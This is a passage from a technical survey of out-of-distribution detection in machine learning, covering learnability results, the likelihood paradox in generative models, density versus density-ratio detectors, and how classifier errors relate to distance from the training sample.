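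Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, discuss a condition that explains the failure. They treat detection as learning a region from examples inside it. The cautious strategy is to accept an input only if it lies in every candidate region that contains the sample, which is the agreement rule applied to membership instead of labels. If the true region is among the candidates, this strategy never accepts an input outside it. Uniform learning is possible exactly when the regions formed by intersecting finitely many candidates have a finite VC dimension, according to a result from the 1980s.

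Boxes meet this condition, because the intersection of boxes is a box. The cautious strategy accepts the smallest box around the sample. A new valid input falls outside this box only if it is more extreme than every sample point in one of 2d directions, so the expected false-alarm rate is at most 2d/(n + 1). With ten features and 999 photographs, the bound is 2%. Regions that each exclude a single point fail the condition, because intersecting them can exclude any finite set of points. Half-planes, which contain everything on one side of a straight line, also fail, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides.

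Ben-David and colleagues' theorem covers programs that must return one of the candidate regions. Suppose the candidates are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. If the sample contains both 1s and 2s but nothing else, the cautious answer is {1, 2}, which is not a candidate. The program can instead return {1, 2, i} with i drawn at random from N numbers, so it accepts any particular outsider with probability at most 1/N. The theorem states that uniform learning is possible exactly when the class of candidates has a finite VC dimension and always lets the program spread the risk in this way. For some classes, no program can succeed without random choices.

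Detection is also learnable for all disjoint pairs if the number of possible inputs is finite and the class of rules is rich enough. Fang and colleagues show that for standard neural networks, this is the only case where detection is learnable for all such pairs. The number of possible digital images of a given size is finite, but for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels it has about 7,400 digits. In the worst case, a program that accepts only images it has seen would need a sample of roughly that many images.

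### A known gap

More useful results require assumptions about where valid inputs lie relative to outsiders. The simplest assumption is a gap, where every valid input is more than a known distance t from every outsider. A program that accepts everything within t of a sample point then never accepts an outsider, and its false-alarm rate is the missing mass at distance t. The program can keep collecting data until that rate is low enough, so detection is non-uniformly learnable.

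Uniform learning also requires a limit on how far the valid inputs extend. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this with a version of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which in ordinary learning shows that no program succeeds on every problem. Their proof uses 3n widely separated points. A random 2n of them are valid inputs and the other n are outsiders, with equal probabilities within each group. After n draws, at least half of the valid points remain unseen, and nothing distinguishes them from outsiders. Rejecting all unseen points gives an error of at least (1 − a)/2, and accepting them all gives an error of a. For any sample size n, no program can keep its expected error below the smaller of these values for every choice of valid points.

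If no two valid inputs are more than a known distance R apart, we can work out a sufficient sample size:

1. All valid inputs lie within R of the first sample point, so they fit in a cube with sides of length 2R.
2. Divide this cube into small cubes with sides of length t/√d. The diagonal of each small cube is t, so one sample point in it is enough for the program to accept the whole small cube.
3. There are about M = (2R√d/t)^d small cubes.
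4. By the argument used earlier for separate kinds, the expected missing mass after n draws is at most M/(en).

The number of balls needed may be much smaller than M, but it still grows exponentially with d. If the valid inputs evenly fill a ball of diameter R, that ball has (R/2t)^d times the volume of a ball of radius t, so covering it takes at least that many balls. The table assumes the gap is a tenth of R.

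| Dimension | Balls needed, at least | Small cubes in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 800 |
| 3 | 125 | about 42,000 |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | about 10^18 |
| 512 | about 10^358 | about 10^1,360 |

In two dimensions, about 5,900 examples are enough for an expected false-alarm rate of 5%. The guarantee is useless in the 512-dimensional feature space of a ResNet-18 if the features vary in all 512 directions. If they lie close to a surface with three intrinsic dimensions, the required number may be closer to the one in the third row.

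### Smooth densities

Without a gap, a smoothness assumption can serve a similar purpose. Garov and Chaudhuri assume that one of the two densities changes by at most C·r^γ over any distance r, with known constants C and γ. They still require the supports to be disjoint.

If the density of outsiders is smooth, outsiders must be rare near valid inputs, because their density is zero at a valid input and at most C·r^γ within a distance r of it. The program divides the space into small cells and accepts every cell that contains a sample point. For example, if valid inputs cover a stretch of length 1 on a line, C and γ both equal 1, and each cell is 0.01 wide, the accepted cells contain at most about 1% of the outsiders. Narrower cells reduce this share but require more data.

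If instead the density of valid inputs is smooth, they must be rare near invalid ones. The program then applies a density threshold, accepting only cells that contain more than a set number of sample points. The night and daylight clusters described earlier violate the smoothness assumption because their density drops abruptly to zero.

Under either assumption, detection is non-uniformly learnable, and it is uniformly learnable if the valid inputs also have bounded extent. But an engineer who assumes the outside density is smooth is making a claim about inputs they have never seen.

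### Convex supports

Another option is to assume that the support of P is *convex*, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The program then accepts the *convex hull* of the sample, the smallest convex region that contains it. In a plane, the hull has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. The hull lies within the support, so it contains no outsiders.

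A new valid input causes a false alarm exactly when adding it to the sample would make it a corner of the hull. By the leave-one-out argument, the expected false-alarm rate is therefore the expected share of n + 1 points that are corners. On a line, at most two points can be corners, so the rate is at most 2/(n + 1). For 1,000 points drawn uniformly at random from a disc, it is about 3.4%.

The hull fails if nearly all the probability lies on the edge of the disc. It is a polygon that touches this circle only at the sample points, so every new point on the circle falls outside the hull, and the false-alarm rate stays near 100% however large the sample. Garov and Chaudhuri adapt their earlier proof to show that no program succeeds for all convex supports in two or more dimensions.

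If P also has a density, none of its probability lies exactly on the edge, and the hull eventually covers almost all of it. To show this, Garov and Chaudhuri use the *Tukey depth* of a point, which is the smallest probability on one side of any line or plane through that point. With enough data, the hull covers all points above any given depth. But the required sample size still can't be bounded in advance, because the probability could lie in a very thin ring just inside the edge.

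High dimension is a problem here too. If 1,000 points come from a continuous distribution in 512 dimensions that is symmetric about its centre, their convex hull has only about a 22% chance of containing even the centre.

The table summarizes Garov and Chaudhuri's results. All rows assume disjoint supports.

| Further assumption | Program | Enough data eventually? | Sample size known in advance? |
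|---|---|---|---|
| None | None works | No | No |
| Known gap t | Balls of radius t | Yes | If the extent is bounded |
| Smooth outside density | Small cells with a sample point | Yes | If the extent is bounded |
| Smooth inside density | Cells with many sample points | Yes | If the extent is bounded |
| Convex support, two or more dimensions | None works | No | No |
| Convex support and a density, two or more dimensions | Convex hull | Yes | No, even if the extent is bounded |

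In all the positive cases, the engineer can make both kinds of error small and therefore does not need to know the share of outsiders.

### Restrictions on outsiders and extra information

Fang and colleagues obtain another positive result by limiting how concentrated the inputs can be. They assume that the density of an equal mixture of P and Q, relative to some reference measure of volume, stays between 1/b and b. They also require the class of rules to be simple and to contain a perfect rule.

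To see why this helps, suppose the program picks the smallest-volume rule that accepts the whole sample. The accepted region is then no larger than the true one, so the volume it wrongly adds is at most the volume it leaves out. P has density at least 2/b in the part left out, and Q has density at most 2b in the part added, so the share of outsiders accepted is at most b² times the false-alarm rate. If b is 2 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the program accepts at most 4% of outsiders.

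The engineer might instead collect unsorted images. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, add a reference sample of this kind to the valid examples. The reference sample can differ from the incoming inputs, as long as no region is much more common among the inputs than in the sample. If at least half of the reference images come from the stream the classifier will face, no region is more than twice as common in the stream as in the sample. With such a sample, every class with a finite VC dimension becomes uniformly learnable, including half-planes. For a VC dimension of 10 and an error of 5%, learning takes on the order of 16,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

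She could also ask an expert whether certain images are valid, including ones she has constructed herself. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that may ask such questions but must never accept an invalid input. It shows that half-planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts become learnable, and that the number of examples and questions needed grows only polynomially with the dimension. But questions do not help if the valid set could be either an entire infinite space or that space with any single point removed, because the program could ask about a million points without finding the missing one.

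### Consequences for the three positions

The result for smooth inside densities also supports the first position. Earlier, density thresholds were optimal if outsiders were evenly spread. Here outsiders can be concentrated anywhere the inside density is zero, provided that this density falls gradually. Decorative boards that look like rare direction signs may violate the zero-density condition.

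For the second position, the impossibility results are compatible with the conformal guarantee, which covers only false alarms. But a program with a 5% false-alarm rate in the starting situation of Garov and Chaudhuri's proof accepts 95% of points on average, so for some choice of y it accepts the outsiders with a probability of about 95% or more. Unlabelled incoming inputs do not entirely remove the difficulty, because a detector that uses them still needs some assumption to separate Balachandran's two indistinguishable situations.

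On the third position, the assumption lies in the list of candidates, and the error measure is also open to doubt. Garov and Chaudhuri note that some outsiders may be easy to label, particularly those in a dense region of overlap far from any class boundary, and they suggest a measure that accounts for this. The catalogue picture of a clean stop sign is one such outsider, yet accepting it counts as a mistake in their theorems.

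### Checking the assumptions on real data

These theorems cover even the most damaging pair in each collection. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that nobody chooses test data so maliciously in practice, which may be one reason detectors do better on benchmarks than the theory suggests. To apply one of the positive results, the engineer needs evidence that its assumptions hold in the representation her detector uses, whether pixels or learned features.

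Bounded extent is the easiest condition to secure, because pixel values have fixed limits and feature vectors can be rescaled to length 1. A gap between valid inputs and outsiders is much harder to establish, because the smallest observed distance between them can shrink but never grow as more examples are collected. Any number of distant outsiders, such as cows, would fail to confirm a large gap, since a single decorative board close to a direction sign would rule it out.

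The representation can also remove a gap that exists between the images themselves. In the extreme case, a detector reduces each image to a single score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that if different inputs can share a score, several distinct outside distributions can produce the same distribution of scores as P. Shifting probability between inputs with equal scores creates such a distribution. A test based only on the score then flags inputs from that distribution no more often than it falsely flags inputs from P.

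She can still check whether a gap is plausible for the outsiders she knows about. Suppose the estimated missing mass falls to 5% only when the balls in feature space have a radius of at least 0.5, but a decorative board lies 0.3 from a photograph in her sample. Balls of that size would accept the board. A radius below 0.3 would exclude it, but would cause too many false alarms unless she collected many more photographs.

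## When density-based detection fails, is the estimate at fault or the idea?

A decorative board can pass a density threshold for two reasons. Its estimated density may be too high, in which case a better estimate would reject the board, or its true density may be high, in which case no estimate would help. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about which reason explains the failures of density-based detectors.

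They usually measure success by the AUROC, the share of pairs, each with one valid input and one outsider, in which the detector rates the valid input as more typical. Suppose three valid photographs have estimated densities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and two outsiders have 0.4 and 0.1. The valid photograph has the higher density in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value below 0.5 means that the detector usually rates outsiders as more typical than valid inputs.

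### The likelihood paradox

Until 2018, many researchers expected to be able to detect foreign images by the low density that generative models assign them. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this with Glow, a normalizing flow, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They reported density in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of coordinates. Lower values therefore mean higher density.

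| Training images | New images from the same set | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the foreign images had the higher density. For CIFAR-10, the difference of 1.075 bits per coordinate adds up to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 coordinates, so the density was typically around 10^994 times higher for a house-number image than for a new CIFAR-10 photograph. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite a later test in which the AUROC for this pair was 0.064.

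Two other types of generative model failed in the same way. Averaging five flows made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension. But when a flow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. If the log density curves downwards around the shared average, inputs closer to that average get a higher density. In one dimension, SVHN's expected advantage in log density is roughly half the curvature times the difference in variance. Moving pixel values towards grey raised the density of both sets, which is consistent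 with this explanation.

Such a reversal can happen without any estimation error. Suppose a valid input consists of d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, and outsiders are generated the same way but with half the standard deviation. Ranking inputs by the true density then gives an AUROC of 0.30 for d = 1, 0.20 for d = 2 and 0.02 for d = 10.

It's less clear whether photographs behave like this. Nalisnick and colleagues' rough calculation predicts the reversal for flows that stretch volume equally everywhere, whatever their parameter values. The true CIFAR-10 density might have the same shape, or these flows might be unable to represent it.

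### The case that the estimate is at fault

Zhang and colleagues blame the estimate. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from a source of animal and vehicle photographs, even with infinitely many draws, so the supports of the two distributions are probably disjoint. If so, the true density is zero at every house number and positive at every valid photograph, and using it as the detector would give an AUROC of 1. A model that assigns higher density to house numbers than to the photographs must then be placing probability outside the true support.

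Supporters of the typical-set explanation reply that a region can have high density but too little probability to produce a draw. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) take the success of their outlier test as a sign that a model can be well estimated even when a density threshold fails. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such tests work because they compensate for estimation errors. They add that if the supports overlapped, no detector could separate the two sets perfectly. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the sets are plainly distinct, but it doesn't prove that the supports are disjoint.

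Their explanation is more convincing because the error can be so small. Suppose a model gives CIFAR-10 photographs 3.46 bits per dimension and gives house numbers no density at all. Suppose we then replace 1% of its probability with a flow trained on SVHN, which in Nalisnick and colleagues' test gave new house numbers 2.057 bits per dimension. Giving that flow only 1% of the weight adds just 6.6 bits, spread over 3,072 coordinates, so the mixed model gives house numbers about 2.06 bits per dimension, which is a higher density than it gives the photographs it was built to model. Yet its score on new CIFAR-10 photographs worsens by less than 0.00001 bits per dimension, so anyone who compares models by that score would miss the difference.

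A model may also be too simple for the data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates this with a fitted bell curve that peaks at a value the real data almost never take. For instance, if half of all inputs lie very close to −1 and the other half very close to 1, the best-fitting bell curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it peaks at 0, where there are no inputs. More data from the same source would not fix this, but a model with two peaks would.

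### The case that even a perfect density would fail

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that better estimates would not be enough, because density depends on how we record the inputs. Replacing a measurement x with an invertible function f(x) divides the density at each point by the local stretching factor, |f′(x)| in one dimension.

Suppose the brightness x of road signs lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so bright signs are more common. One camera records x, another records x² and a third records x³.

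| Recorded value | Density of a sign with x = 0.2 | Density of a sign with x = 0.9 | Signs rejected at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 1.8 | the darkest, with x below 0.22 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | no basis for choosing any |
| x³ | 3.3 | 0.74 | the brightest, with x above 0.97 |

The three cameras photograph the same signs, and each recording can be converted into the others without loss. All three densities are exactly right, but the first detector rejects the darkest signs and the third rejects the brightest.

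Le Lan and Dinh prove that one can choose coordinates to produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. Let p(x) be the data density and s(x) any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum. In one dimension, the new coordinate z = ∫ p(t)/s(t) dt has slope p(x)/s(x), so the density in z is p(x) / (p(x)/s(x)) = s(x). In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training a flow to turn the data into a standard normal distribution therefore doesn't determine which inputs end up near the centre.

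They conclude that density thresholds violate a reasonable principle: given unlimited data, whether an input is an anomaly should not depend on the coordinates used to represent it. A perfect classifier's labels don't depend on the coordinates, since a stop sign is still a stop sign in any file format.

Density can mislead even with ordinary pixel values, which nobody chose in order to fool a detector. In an example by Le Lan and Dinh, nearly all the pixels in a picture are shades of black, spread over a cube of colour values with sides of length 10. About one in 1,000 is white and one in 10,000 is a certain dark grey, and each of these colours fills a cube with sides of length 1. Black pixels are about 1,000 times as common as white ones but fill 1,000 times the volume, so both colours have a density of about 0.001, while the grey has 0.0001. A density threshold would reject the grey pixels,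 which blend in with the black, before the white ones, which most people would pick out as anomalies.

The choice of coordinates matters more in high dimensions. Even the 10^994-fold gap in density between house numbers and photographs would disappear if new coordinates stretched each of the 3,072 directions about 2.1 times as much around house numbers as around photographs.

The two arguments are compatible because they start from different assumptions. As Zhang and colleagues say, a perfect density separates disjoint supports in any coordinates, because zero divided by a stretching factor is still zero. Le Lan and Dinh assume a positive density everywhere, and point out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either image set would make the supports overlap. Noise that slight would still leave most outsiders with an extremely low density, so the overlap matters less for cows than for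 boards that closely resemble real signs.

### Detection needs a ratio

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to density for a more basic reason. The best test ranks inputs by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of outside to inside density, but a model of p gives only the denominator. The ratio also stays the same when the coordinates change, because the change divides both densities by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios for this reason, but note that using them requires an explicit guess about the anomalies.

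Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with valid inputs drawn from a normal distribution p with mean 0 and outliers drawn from a normal distribution q with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is e^(2x−2), which increases with x, so the best detector gives larger values higher outlier scores. A detector that uses the true density of valid inputs instead gives higher scores to values farther from 0 in either direction.

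Let X be a valid input and Y an outsider. The true density ranks them correctly when |Y| > |X|, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.921, so the AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079², or about 0.855. The best detector ranks them correctly whenever Y > X, so its AUROC is higher, at 0.921.

A badly wrong model can come arbitrarily close to this optimum. For example, a bell curve with the right standard deviation but the wrong mean μ ranks inputs by their distance from μ.

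| Mean of the model | Average loss in log density on valid inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.921 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

The models with means −1 and 1 fit the valid data equally badly, but one is nearly optimal and the other is no better than chance. Which one does well depends on which side the outsiders are on. If the outsiders had a mean of −2, the two results would be reversed. If half of them came from each side, the ratio would rise with the distance from 0, and the true density would be the best possible detector. So the example shows how much an engineer could gain by knowing where the outsiders are, but it doesn't give an engineer who knows nothing about them a reason to prefer a bad fit.

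Zhang and colleagues had already proved that, when the supports overlap, a suitably wrong model can detect better than the true density, and demonstrated this with a partly trained network. They took the result as a reason to doubt that the supports overlap in practice, whereas Li and colleagues take it as a reason to doubt density-based detection itself.

### Li and colleagues' experiments

In three experiments, Li and colleagues compared how well a model fits valid data with how well it detects outsiders. In the first, they modeled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 network as a mixture of bell curves, one for each class, which is the model behind the Mahalanobis score. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary, the fit steadily worsened. But the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from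 other classes, steadily rose.

In the second, they trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on photographs of celebrities and used CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution inputs. The flows that fitted worst were also poor at detecting these inputs, but past a certain point, flows that fitted better had lower AUROCs.

The third experiment used a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet. The detection score was the model's error in predicting the noise added to an image, which approximates a bound on the log density. The score distinguished ImageNet images from iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals reasonably well, but failed badly with close-up pictures of textures. The model could often restore noisy texture pictures accurately, although it had never trained on any.

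These results show that a better fit does not reliably mean better detection. They don't refute Zhang and colleagues, because none of these models is the true density, and the 1% mixture above shows that a model can fit very well on average and still contain a disastrous error.

Li and colleagues make a similar argument about detectors built on classifiers, since a classifier learns only what helps it tell the known labels apart. They trained a small network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features, so the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

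The AUROC of a linear classifier trained on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images gives an estimate of what a detector could achieve with the same features. The ordinary Mahalanobis score's AUROC was much lower, partly because the score gives weight to features that are irrelevant to the out-of-distribution images in question. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. However, choosing those directions required examples of the out-of-distribution images, and directions that helped with one out-of-distribution dataset made detection worse on others.

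Scores based on a classifier's confidence have a different weakness, because they measure uncertainty about which label is right. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks on three collections of outsiders, with thresholds that accepted 95% of valid images. On average, 66.5% of outsiders passed when the score was the highest label probability, and over 60% passed with each of three related scores. The networks assigned high confidence to many outsiders and low confidence to valid images that show several objects and so have more than one correct label. The AUROC for distinguishing such images from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

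A test on language gave even worse results. The network classified whether one sentence follows from another, and was right 96.3% of the time on data like its training data. At the same 95% threshold, it accepted at least 95% of examples from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, so its detection was no better than chance. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so many of these examples may be in-distribution under the third position.

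Larger networks reduced these errors slowly. The largest, a vision transformer called ViT-G/14 trained on images from across the internet, still accepted between 45% and 56% of ImageNet-OOD, depending on the score. Even the linear classifier with access to out-of-distribution images fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on its features. A non-linear classifier or different features might separate the images better, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible.

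### Where density works

Density does much better in other settings. Järve and colleagues used a diffusion model to estimate the density of a network's features instead of the image's pixels, and they also tested it on the pair of datasets that started the dispute. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, they obtained an AUROC of 0.93, far above the 0.064 of the earlier pixel-based flow and close to the 0.945 of the best method they compared.

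The paper attributes the earlier failures to pixel space, where density mostly reflects low-level statistics, but some of its other results point to estimation error. After 59 rounds of training, the exact density could not separate in-distribution features from out-of-distribution ones, but after 2,000 rounds it could. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the density of new in-distribution images drifted away from that of the training images, which suggests overfitting.

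Järve and colleagues also report that better density estimators generally gave better detection, but their comparison only partly supports this. A mixture of bell curves can represent more complicated distributions than a single bell curve, yet its detection was worse in five of six tests. Unlike Li and colleagues, they did not vary the fit of one model step by step.

They also suggest, without proving it, that some choice of coordinates always spreads the outsiders evenly, which would make density the best possible score. In one dimension, this is easy if the outsiders' distribution is known and has positive density. The new coordinate is the share of outsiders below x. Its slope is the outsiders' density q(x), so the density of valid inputs changes from p(x) to p(x)/q(x), the inverse of Li and colleagues' ratio. Finding the right coordinates is therefore equivalent to knowing the ratio.

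The strongest evidence for density-based detection comes from tables of measurements, such as medical or financial records. Kim and colleagues trained a simple flow on half of the normal rows in each of 47 datasets, then tested it on the remaining normal rows and all the anomalies. Its average AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best of 13 other detectors, and it ranked first or second on 40% of the datasets. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, about yeast, where eight of the other detectors also scored below 0.5. Kim and colleagues tuned every method for the highest average AUROC on these same datasets, so all the scores are somewhat inflated, but the comparison is still informative.

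Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast with images to dimension and correlation, since most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns and the columns vary more independently than neighbouring pixels do. The estimated intrinsic dimension was at most 2% of the number of coordinates in four image sets, but 39% to 81% in four example tables.

Their theory starts from an exact formula. For a perfect model, the average log density of valid inputs minus that of outsiders is

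KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P),

where the entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far the outsiders' distribution Q is from P. The expression is negative when outsiders are much less spread out than valid inputs without being very different from them. In the example with half the spread, each dimension contributes 0.318 − 0.693 = −0.375, so the reversal grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

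To test this, Kim and colleagues reduced images to fewer coordinates. With CIFAR-100 as the valid data and house numbers as outsiders, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 coordinates to 0.35 with 30. When they swapped the two sets, it fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Reducing the dimension moved both rankings closer to chance but did not correct the wrong one. Whether the ranking is right or wrong depends on how the outsiders compare with the valid inputs.

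This suggests another possible reason for the good results on tables. Anomalies such as faulty readings may be more scattered than normal rows, which would make them resemble the evenly spread outsiders for which density is the best test. The experiments do not separate this explanation from the effect of dimension.

### What more data would cure

If a model can represent the distribution but has too few samples to learn it, more valid data should help. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 handwritten digits. Their best score overall measured how far the network's output for an input was from its outputs for nearby training examples, a rough substitute for density. The table gives its AUROC.

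| Outsiders | 500 digits | 1,000 digits | 5,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Japanese characters | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Letters in various fonts | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Characters from 50 alphabets | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The networks' accuracy on digits also rose, from 93% to 98%, so the improvement may come from better features as well as denser coverage.

More training data can make some detectors worse. One approach flags inputs on which a model is uncertain because the training data have not fully determined its parameters. Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty vanishes with unlimited in-distribution data, even though out-of-distribution inputs still exist. In their test with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew. Raina and Schmah found that a score of this kind kept improving up to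 5,000 training digits, so the decline may begin only with larger samples.

If a model or its features cannot represent the relevant difference, the remedy is to change them. Adding a second peak would fix the bell curve that is highest in an empty gap, and a network that had learned to recognize dogs would probably separate them from cats. Broader training can supply such features, but how well this works depends partly on which outside inputs the model must detect. Among 54 networks that Li and colleagues compared, detection of ImageNet-OOD was much better for those that had also trained on a larger collection containing the same outside classes.

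No amount of valid data will help where outsiders have a high true density in the chosen coordinates. The engineer then needs an assumption about q, or examples to estimate it from. These examples help mainly with similar outsiders. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "outside" class. It correctly placed bottles and cans in the outside class, but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a network to be uncertain about a broad collection of outsiders improved detection on most of their benchmarks, though not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects with an altered appearance.

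Even the choice of detector draws on experience with out-of-distribution inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best detector varies with the geometry of a network's features and with how different the out-of-distribution inputs are. They used eight measurements of that geometry to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network. The average performance gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any fixed choice. The method needs no out-of-distribution inputs for the new network, but it relies on tests of other networks on such inputs to determine which detectors work.

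If a decorative board passed the engineer's detector only because the estimated density was too high, another 100,000 photographs of valid signs could correct the estimate enough to reject it. If valid signs really are common around the board in her feature space, she would do better to photograph a few hundred boards and estimate the density ratio between signs and boards there. She would learn little about other kinds of outsiders from those photographs.

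## Are classifiers wrong more often where the sample is thin?

Rejecting photographs far from the sample makes sense only if the classifier is more likely to mislabel them. If mistakes were equally common everywhere, the engineer's detector would discard the same share of correct labels as incorrect ones, and the labels she kept would be no more reliable than before.

### Why distance should matter

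Suppose a network predicts a number, such as the probability that a sign is a 50-limit. If neither the prediction nor the true probability changes quickly from one photograph to the next, a prediction that is accurate at the training examples must still be fairly accurate close to them. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) turns this into a bound. Let f̂(x) be the prediction at x, f₀(x) the true value, and L the fastest rate at which the gap between them can change with distance. Then

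(f̂(x) − f₀(x))² ≤ 2T + 2L²R²,

where T is the average squared error at the k training examples nearest to x, and R is the distance to the farthest of those k. With T = 0.01 and L = 1, the error at x is at most 0.2 if R is 0.1, and at most 0.72 if R is 0.5. This is only an upper limit, so a prediction far from the sample can still be right.

*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) studies methods that predict by averaging the labels of the nearest examples. It shows that neighbours are informative within a critical distance, which depends on how quickly the label probabilities change and how much error the user will tolerate. For example, if a label's probability changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, neighbours within 0.1 can bias the average by at most 0.05. More data makes the neighbours more likely to fall within the critical distance but does not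 change that distance. If the engineer knew how quickly the label probabilities change, she could use this distance as the radius r when she estimates the missing mass.

### Measurements on images

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and it labelled 92.9% of the 10,000 test photographs correctly. To compare error with distance, he calculated how far each test photograph was in feature space from the centre of its predicted class, which is a cruder measure than density. The table sorts the test photographs from safest to riskiest, once by distance and once by the network's highest label probability, and gives the error rate in each group, calculated from his error counts.

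| Group of test photographs | Error rate, sorted by distance | Error rate, sorted by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safest 5,000 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Next 2,000 | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Next 1,000 | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| Next 1,000 | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| Riskiest 1,000 | 24.7% | 42.5% |

Mistakes were about 25 times as common in the tenth of inputs farthest from the sample as in the nearest half. Yet three-quarters of the labels in that farthest tenth were correct, and confidence separated mistakes from correct labels better than distance did, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.82. Adding distance to two confidence scores lowered the AUROC to 0.88. These results come from a single training run and a very simple distance measure, so a better measure might separate them more accurately.

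Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, came closer to measuring density. Each unit in the last hidden layer of their networks is either active or inactive for a given image. They treat two images as close if few units differ, and use this to calculate P, the share of smoothed training density around an image's pattern of active units. Their risk score is

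(training error nearby) + (1/P) × √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ),

where N is the number of training examples and 1 − δ is the confidence level of the bound. If P halves, the second term doubles.

On CIFAR-10, this score identified mistakes with an AUROC of 0.91 for one network and 0.89 for another, matching the best confidence score. The density that a normalizing flow assigned to the images was almost useless, at 0.52 and 0.58. So sample density can predict errors well when measured in the classifier's own features. However, Ji and colleagues tuned their score to find mistakes on validation images, so it uses some knowledge of where the networks fail.

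The earlier *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty* (2019) also uses a classifier's past mistakes. It trains a small model on information about an image's neighbours, because density is "unlikely to be linearly correlated" with accuracy.

The relation can disappear when the images change. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested ImageNet networks on 77 sets of unusual images. Most sets contained photographs with added noise, blur or similar damage. One contained drawings and other renditions of familiar objects, and another contained natural photographs that are especially hard for networks. The table gives the average AUROC for telling mistakes from correct labels.

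| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearby training images | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Trust score | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Highest label probability | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

For the first network, plain distance identified mistakes no better than chance, possibly because nearly every image in such a set is unusual, so the correctly classified images are also far from the training data. The trust score does better because it compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the other classes.

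Shin and Kim found that the network's confidence already captures most of the information that distance gives about mistakes. The useful part it misses is how unusual an image is for its predicted class, measured after removing the 512 directions in which the features vary most. Combining this measure with confidence did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests by their main measure, but it raised the average AUROC of the three networks in the table by less than 0.01. It also cannot detect an image that looks typical of the wrong class, as the decorative blue board did.

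### Right far away, wrong close by

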